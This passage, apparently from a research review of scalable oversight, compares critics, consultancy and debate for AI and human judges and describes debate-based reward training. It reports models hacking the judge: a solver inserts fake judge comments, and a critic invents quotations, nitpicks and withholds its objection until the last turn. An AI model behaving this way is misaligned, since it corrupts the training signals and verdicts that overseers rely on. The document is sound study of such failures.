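A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. For the three pairs that improved, the verdicts after one critique and after a full debate agreed in 94 to 99% of cases. One critique closed 46 to 62% of the gap between the judge's unaided accuracy and 100%. With the larger Qwen pair, labelling one answer cost about 1.6 cents with the judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. The experiment covered labelling existing answers but not training, where the later speeches might still be useful.

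According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

In one successful case, a program had to build a tree from *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Working alone, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the smallest achievable total was 5, and rejected the program. In one of the failures, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic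 named that input, but the judge then wrote a table that gave the program a special rule for zero that it didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges did their own checks, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning on correct verdicts. In the three pairs that improved, judges did their own checks in 78 to 100% of these cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. No person checked Claude Opus's ratings, but rating errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

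Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. The pairs that improved were also the most capable, and the two conditions always held or failed together. No pair combined a much better critic with a judge that merely repeated it, so the experiment can't show that the second condition is needed for a gain in accuracy. In every row of the table, the judge with one critique is within about two and a half points of the critic, as it would also be if judges mostly copied.

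### What to compare the critic with

Comparing the judge and critic together with the judge alone shows whether the critic adds anything. To find out whether the judge adds anything, the pair can be compared with simply accepting the stronger model's answers, or its verdicts as critic. Assigned consultancy, the original version, in which the adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, shows how well the judge does when that answer may be false. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use.

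Comparing debate with assigned consultancy can make debate look much better than it is. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when it chooses its own answers. Under assigned consultancy it argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. If debate brings the judge to 75%, it beats consultancy by 25 points, but accepting the model's own answers would have been 15 points better than debate. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task they tried but had mixed results against unaided judging.

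Assigned consultancy also becomes a weaker baseline as models improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in earlier experiments agreed more readily with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate when the consultants' answers were assigned. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar effect when GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate. Confidently wrong consultants sharply reduced its accuracy. A growing advantage over this baseline may therefore only mean that consultants have become more persuasive.

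The earlier experiments assigned answers for a good reason, which a researcher involved in them explained in the comments on Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024). If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room to measure how much information the judge gets from each protocol. Assigning answers so that deferring scores only 50% makes that easier to measure. This suits research into how debate works, but a developer choosing a procedure needs to know what happens when the model picks its own answers.

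Roger argues that open consultancy can beat debate. He imagines a judge who finds true arguments more convincing on average, but whose reaction to any particular argument is noisy and unpredictable. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions and does little better than chance. A consultant trained to convince can't predict the noise, so its best policy is always to argue for the truth, and the developer can adopt the answer it chooses. Another commenter objected that the truth may not be more convincing when a judge hears only one side. A non-expert might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and see the difference only by comparing them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, and thought it an open empirical question when the interaction between arguments starts to matter. For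 present models, it is safest to include open consultancy in the test.

Researchers can test whether the interaction between debaters matters by comparing debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this comparison to measure how much the debaters' refutations contribute. Elasky and colleagues tested a variant in which two consultants each wrote and defended their own answer, to check whether debate won only because it used more computation. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

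Even open consultancy can be too weak a baseline. In a June 2026 update that added math problems, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy for five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the five was gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer. Consultancy lowered the judge's score, and debate did not raise it above the unaided level. A single critique clearly improved on unaided judging in four of the eight combinations.

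The choice of baseline also changes which errors the critic seems to prevent. Elasky and colleagues stress that debate makes judges accept fewer wrong answers, which is valuable if the labels will later serve as rewards. For the two Opus models, the judge accepted wrong answers in 27.7% of all cases under consultancy and 18.5% under debate. But when the same judge worked alone, the figure was only 16.0%. Although one critique raised it to 19.2%, accuracy improved greatly because the correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 21.0% of cases to 0.8%.

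An unsuitable prompt can also weaken the baseline. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and construct their own tests. Without those instructions, the larger Qwen pair's judge improved by 8.5 points when working alone and hardly changed when it had a critique. Removing them lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. A developer should find the best prompt for the unaided judge before crediting the critic with any gain.

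### Did the measure create the gain?

The paper answers the objection about macro-F1 by calculating what random guessing would score. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge said "correct" 86.4% of the time under consultancy and 79.0% under debate. Guessing at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so the difference in how often the judge said "correct" explains only about one point of the 14-point gain.

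They also gave results on two measures that don't improve just because a judge accepts or rejects more often. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. It rose by 13 to 14 points for the three pairs that had improved in the original experiments. Youden's J, which expresses the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0, improved significantly in all five combinations where they had claimed a benefit. Matthews correlation, calculated from the published error rates, also rose, from 0.44 to 0.67 for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.60 to 0.83 for Gemini and from 0.36 to 0.61 for Opus. It barely changed for the other two pairs, going from 0.57 to 0.60 and from 0.47 to 0.49.

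So the replies do answer the objection about whether the benefit exists, though one of their examples is mistaken. According to that example, the Opus judge always agreed with the consultant and so had a macro-F1 of 0.378. A judge that accepted everything would get that score, but the paper's own tables give this judge 0.615.

The size of the benefit still depends heavily on the measure. In the three original successes, accuracy rose by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, while macro-F1 rose by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points, balanced accuracy by 6.3 and accuracy by 2.5. An audit should therefore report all four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

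### Checking and copying

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from the critic's better judgment, and that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" it. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the questions, since questions that fool a critic tend to be hard for the judge too. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

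This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the transcripts, but a judge's checks can be superficial. When the judge in the tree problem first accepted the faulty program, it produced a neat table of checks, none of which tested the part with the error. A developer can test for copying more directly by planting false objections to correct answers and false endorsements of wrong ones, then counting how often the judge accepts them.

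If the judge only copies the critic, the developer could drop the judge and use the critic's labels. This would save money without reducing accuracy. The judge is worth keeping if the planted errors show that it can catch a critic that turns out to be unreliable, as may happen once the critic's verdicts are used in training.

### A cooperative alternative

A judge too weak to weigh an argument may do better with a less demanding format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models started from different answers, identified the point on which they disagreed, and could change their answers over up to five turns, after which the judge read the discussion. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. The study used only difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two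 models had answered correctly.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average after cooperation, 57.0% after reading two independent cases, 49.2% after debate and 19.6% with no help. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge with one pair of models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from a continuing disagreement, while a weak one does better with a settled answer.

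The judge did almost nothing in the cooperative format. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 cases out of 607. Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the full procedure scored. The discussion did seem to help when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Accuracy after cooperation then averaged about 59%, compared with about 50% for following either model alone. The format relies on both models honestly looking for the truth. It is a reasonable way to combine two trusted models, but it gives a weak judge little power to supervise them.

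### When to use a critic

A critic is worth using if its own verdicts beat the unaided judge's by more than the uncertainty in the audit, and if the judge does better with the critic than without it. If the judge also resists planted errors, its labels have some protection against a bad critic. If it doesn't, the labels are effectively the critic's, and the developer should trust them no more than the critic.

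The critic should give only one critique unless further speeches correct more verdicts than they make wrong on the audit's own items. For the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections without improving macro-F1.

If the critic is no better than the judge, as with the gpt-oss pair on code, improving the prompt or using a stronger judge is a better choice than adding a critic or a debate. If the judge is so weak that it accepts whatever it reads, the developer might as well take the stronger model's verdict directly and record that nobody has checked it.

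Whether a critic helps can change with every new model. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a copy of the critic's own model, the gain from one critique fell from 18.5 points of macro-F1 to 4.6. The score with a critique stayed at about 0.85, but the judge's score without one rose from 0.66 to 0.80. A developer who upgrades the judge should repeat the audit before deciding to keep using the critic.

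## Helping people label the outputs of current models

The most direct use of a critic or a debate with a human judge is to help the judge label outputs. A team can use the labels as training data, to measure how often a model makes mistakes, or to decide which answers need fixing. In each case, the gain is the number of extra mistakes that raters catch minus the number of sound answers they reject, and the team can count both.

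### The procedure

1. Choose the items. A random sample shows how common mistakes are. If the aim is to find mistakes, raters' time is better spent on answers that the critic objects to or that an AI rater is unsure about. Mix in some answers with planted flaws and some that experts have confirmed as sound.
2. Have the rater judge each answer unaided, and record the verdict, the rater's confidence and the time taken.
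3. Show the critique or the debate.
4. Record a second judgment, and keep the first.
5. Have experts label a random sample, including items on which the rater and the critic agreed, and compare both judgments with theirs.

On a random tenth or so of the items, raters can skip step 3 and just look again. Otherwise the critic gets credit for catching mistakes that a second look would have caught.

Without the first judgment from step 2, nobody can tell whether the critic corrected the rater or misled them. A rater who sees the AI's opinion first may also never form their own. Step 2 takes time, and a team in a hurry will want to drop it. On routine batches, the team could instead collect first judgments for only a sample of the items.

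### From summaries to code review

In the earliest large test, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers at OpenAI to find as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles. The labellers sometimes worked alone and sometimes saw up to eight critiques written by a model, any of which they could adopt with a click. They found about 50% more faults when they had the critiques.

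To check whether the extra faults were real, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote those summaries judged 73% of the unaided objections valid and 71% of the assisted ones. Labellers took only slightly longer with help, mostly because they had more faults to write down. They edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. The critiques were probably good enough to leave alone, rather than accepted carelessly, since the share of valid objections hardly fell.

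A planted flaw gives ground truth only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets ground truth from experts instead. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. The participants are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that experts can still check their results.

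Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat freely with a language model while they answered multiple-choice questions. On specialised exam questions, people and the model each scored 57.2% alone, and people using the model scored 75.4%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer, people alone scored 48.6%, the model alone 59.2% and people using the model 76.8%. When the model reasoned step by step and the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts, it scored 65.6% on the exam questions and 66.9% on the story questions, still about ten points below people using the model.

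The study had only four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided, and sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when a rater's labels are the only source of truth. Even so, the participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and on the exam questions their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. They found it useful to ask the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers", which is also the reason for recording a first judgment.

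OpenAI then tried critics on its own labelling work with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took most of their tasks from OpenAI's training pipeline and hired reviewers from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They could test the bugs on a critic, and were told to make sure it missed each one at least one time in three.

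CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each item. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly they favoured longer critiques, but they didn't know which setting would be best for labelling. Human reviewers helped mostly by removing false reports. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

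The researchers also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. When raters reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques, they did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and nobody established which of the two raters was right. Still, sending approved answers back for review when a critic flags a problem is a low-effort way to find bad labels.

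OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It adds that the company was beginning to build such critics into its labelling pipeline. These statements don't show whether the resulting labels produced better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that they would, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases that might make training worse.

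### Evidence without a verdict

Raters who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its labels if they are used only where its confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker with web search 87.7%, so using the raters' labels for every sentence would have lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore used raters only for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of raters 71.3%. Using the majority vote there and the fact-checker's labels everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters are given AI help, how it appears on their screen can decide whether it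 helps at all.

The researchers then tried nine forms of help on the uncertain sentences. Only one, which showed search results and quoted evidence without reasoning or a verdict, made individual raters significantly more accurate than working alone. Where the fact-checker's verdict was right, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate with this help and 61.5% without it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. A one-turn debate, which showed raters two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, neither helped nor hurt, and the raters may have ignored it.

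Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters handled the uncertain sentences. Some of the last two percentage points may have come from practice, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool again, individual raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then, the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing the full write-up with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A team whose raters stay for months might gain more from training them than from giving them a critic, and should repeat the comparison as they improve.

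Dividing the work by the AI's confidence doesn't always help either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of raters with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, dividing the work was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the raters or only the model, whichever was more accurate overall. People and the AI made different mistakes, and a perfect rule would have gained more than ten points. But neither the AI's confidence nor the raters' agreement separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to achieve that gain.

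### Debates for raters who hold mistaken beliefs

Raters also have prior beliefs, and a critique has to work despite them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 34 people with mainstream views about Covid and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies with assigned answers.

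Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics isn't statistically significant. The paper's abstract presents these leads as improvements, but compared with their own first judgments, both groups gained about seven points from debate. In consultancy, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points while sceptics gained five. Most of the harm in consultancy came from wrong consultants contradicting judges who had been right. In 140 such sessions, only 49% of the judges kept the correct answer.

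Debate made the judges more accurate, but it took a lot of time. The 448 debates lasted about 11 minutes each, or about 82 hours in total, and the judges ended with about 31 more correct judgments than they started with. That is roughly two hours and 40 minutes of a rater's time for each additional correct label.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers judges who started out less well informed. The researchers collected 507 human decisions on ten scientific and technical topics. They first asked each person about a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it. Each person then chose between two specific statements, such as ones about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Most of them then read a debate, in which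 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again.

| What the judges did | Number | Right before (%) | Right at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0 | 62.2 |
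| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| Read a debate; majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Read a debate; vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Only the plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. In the plain debate, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. Accuracy improved most among those who held the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. About 35% of those who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. That pattern doesn't fit people becoming confused and guessing, which could also raise accuracy that starts below 50%. In consultancy, accuracy didn't improve, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

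Even so, 57.6% is a poor score on a choice between two statements. Guessing would get 46 of 92 answers right on average, and the judges got 53, a difference that chance could easily produce. The debates did correct misconceptions, but a developer couldn't use one such judge's verdict as a label. The judges were a hard case, since about half started with a false belief about the topic. The researchers also wrote the statements, and no subject expert checked them.

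Voting looks better, but the researchers only simulated it, by grouping people afterwards who had read the same debate in three of the experiments. Judges in those experiments were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority vote of three such judges with independent errors would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the 62.5% observed. Weighting the votes by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool, so a team could keep the confident verdicts and send the remaining items to someone better qualified. Discussing the debate afterwards made people more confident but no more accurate.

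Results for AI judges without induced beliefs were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no clear change, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a mixture of true and false beliefs. A team that replaces its human raters with AI judges to save money can't assume that a debate format that helped people will also help the AI judges.

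### The cost of catching one more flaw

A higher catch rate isn't enough to justify a critic, because someone has to deal with its false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 answers to label, and 30 of them contain a serious flaw. A rater costs $30 an hour, and the critic costs 5 cents an answer. Whenever a rater flags an answer, an expert spends 20 minutes checking it, which costs $30.

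| | One rater | One rater with a critic | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, out of 30 | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| False alarms, out of 70 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Rater minutes per answer | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Cost of rating | $500 | $605 | $1,000 |
| Cost of expert checks | $570 | $900 | $780 |
| Total | $1,070 | $1,505 | $1,780 |
| Cost per flaw caught | $71 | $72 | $94 |

The critic finds six more flaws for $435, or $72.50 each. Another rater finds four more for $710, or $177.50 each, because flaws that one person misses tend to be hard for the next person too. The critic is clearly cheaper per flaw here, but its advantage depends on its precision. If it raised 20 false alarms instead of nine, the extra expert checks would increase the cost of each additional flaw found to $127.50.

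Without the expert checks, the critic looks much less useful. A rater working alone mislabels 19 answers, missing a flaw in 15 and raising a false alarm on four. With the critic, the rater mislabels 18, nine of each kind. This is an improvement only if a missed flaw does at least about as much damage as a false alarm, which is probably true when the labels are used to reward a model.

The critic also helps less as the model improves. Suppose only 50 answers in 1,000 have a serious flaw and the raters' error rates with and without the critic stay the same. The critic reduces the missed flaws from 25 to 15 but raises the false alarms from about 54 to about 122, so the total number of wrong labels rises from 79 to 137. A critic that improved the labels for one generation of models can therefore make them worse for the next, even if the critic and the raters haven't changed.

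### Deference, false alarms and raters who stop checking

Overall accuracy can almost completely hide raters' deference to AI help. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly deceptive answers and possibly unsafe plans for AI agents. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task, so the help seemed to make little difference.

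But the help made committees less accurate on the items that the model got wrong by itself. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with candidate answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. If the labels were meant to correct the model, the help removed about two fifths of the corrections. On one set of unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%. Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to conditions at random, and the answers they used to decide which items the model got wrong weren't always the advice that the raters had seen. Still, drops this large, with two models and two kinds of help, are hard to attribute to chance.

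This happened even though the candidate answers appeared in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about conversations. The wrong answer that the model ranked highest presumably also looked most convincing to people. This is a good reason to show raters evidence they can check, as Jain and colleagues did, instead of a finished answer.

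A team can check for deference by counting how many verdicts change from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, on items whose correct answer it knows. In the debates about scientific topics, corrections outnumbered new mistakes 19 to four. In the consultancies, there were 16 corrections and 18 new mistakes, so the advice changed many verdicts without making them more accurate overall. A team can test for deference more directly by planting false critiques, as when testing an AI judge for copying.

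False alarms show up first in the expert checks. If raters flag more answers each month but experts confirm a shrinking share of the flags, either the critic is reporting flaws that don't exist or the model has improved and its answers have fewer real flaws. Tracking how often raters reject answers already known to be sound can distinguish the two, because that rate will rise only in the first case. If it does rise, shortening the critiques or requiring the critic to quote the passage it objects to may be enough to fix the problem.

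Raters who have stopped checking are harder to spot, because their labels can look excellent as long as the critic is good. Some interfaces encourage this. In Shi and colleagues' divided tasks on cultural knowledge, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so raters were mostly looking over finished work. Second judgments that take only a few seconds are a warning sign, and so is confidence that rises while accuracy on the audited items doesn't. First judgments can also get worse if raters learn to expect help and save their effort for later. To detect this, a team can compare the accuracy of current first judgments with the accuracy of those made before it introduced the critic, on items of similar difficulty. If accuracy has fallen, the critic may be doing little more than correcting errors it caused.

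## Using a critic to make a training reward harder to exploit

When a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the model gets thousands of chances to find what the judge gets wrong. Adding a critic to the training loop can reduce the reward the model gets from exploiting those mistakes, because the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the model's answer is wrong.

### The training loop

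The simplest version has two roles and a judge:

1. Alice receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything except the private reasoning and votes several times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.
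5. The training algorithm makes high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

If six of eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so each side can gain only at the other's expense. Alice and Bob can be the same model with different prompts. Some versions add a third turn in which Alice answers the critique.

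At deployment, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues don't mind much what Bob writes as long as it improves Alice's answers. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported results from running this loop at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the problems kept out of training. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

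The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the correct answers, which served as a practical ceiling. Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at 72.63% without Bob, 74.74% with him and 77.30% with the correct answers. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is fragile because it is one small difference divided by another, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if the ceiling were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without Bob and four with him, and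 the runs used different word limits or prompts.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without Bob, accuracy fell as Alice learned to exploit the judge, whereas with him it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak. The 72.63% also overstates the baseline's performance in practice, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know to stop training at that point.

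Checking the reward on new problems doesn't help much either. The gap between the reward on training problems and on held-out ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Without Bob, Alice learned one such trick, which was to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training included Bob, Alice didn't develop this habit, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

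The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes gave herself away by mentioning the instruction. Training then taught her to ignore it, with or without Bob, and with the ordinary judge her accuracy reached about its usual peak. This is probably because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that the test is mild, because a model that had acquired a bad goal through training might not drop it so easily.

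### An extra round for a weaker judge

To test a judge that couldn't work out the answer by itself, Kenton and colleagues removed its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit this judge very quickly. A critique from Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice answer the critique slowed it further. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a critique alone. The ordinary judge had gained nothing from the extra turn in preliminary runs, so the turn is probably worth adding only when the judge is too weak to check a critique.

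The debates before this judge were unimpressive. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice answered in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than when it read only Bob's attack.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob can hack the judge too. Alice's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs where he won nearly every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, while leaving Bob's private reasoning unrestricted. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default produce a critic that hacks the judge. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit can also penalise valid critiques.

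Instructions didn't restrain Bob. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and called misleading the judge a failure of his role. Another told him to find the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he nitpicked and hardly ever conceded under either prompt. His reward depended only on the judge's votes against Alice, so training removed any honesty the first prompt had given him.

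In a similar experiment earlier in 2026, with open models and easier mathematics problems, the share of Alice's solutions that were correct kept rising even though Bob, the critic, learned to mislead the judge. Bob learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, he first agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers showed only one run of each protocol. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had largely mastered these problems before training, which they think is why the experimenters limited its reasoning.

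Answers can improve while the judge gets worse because many training algorithms compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce those that score above average. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Bob, the critic, then learns to discredit every answer, and the acceptance rates fall to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but it still accepts them 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so Alice, who writes the answers, still learns to be correct. If Bob drives both rates to zero, all her answers score the same and she learns nothing. A developer can therefore tolerate some unfair criticism, but only while correct answers score clearly higher than wrong ones.

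Other rules might control Bob better than a word limit. For example, he could lose reward whenever Alice shows that his objection is spurious, or both sides could write their final statements without seeing each other's. It isn't clear whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether Bob would just find another way to exploit it.

Where the task allows it, a more reliable solution is to replace the judge's decision with an external check. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then compares the statement with Wikipedia or tests the program. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fault is real, however persuasive its criticism is, and otherwise the answering model gets the reward.

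The method also needs far fewer checks. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained to write eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic took 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for training that checked every fact. It also produced slightly more accurate biographies, with 88.9% of facts correct compared with 86.7%. But the method depends on accurate verdicts from the validator. When the researchers replaced those verdicts with random ones, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

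### Does the critic need training?

Training Bob along with Alice makes the process slower and less stable, so a developer would prefer to use an existing model as a fixed critic. The evidence on whether that works is mixed.

Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies oversight protocols, tested this in 2026 using best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers calculated how often Alice would be correct if she always submitted the highest-scoring of N solutions. Raising N imitates more training. They could strengthen Bob in the same way, by having him submit the most damaging of several critiques. The experiment used 28 questions and cost about $500 per question.

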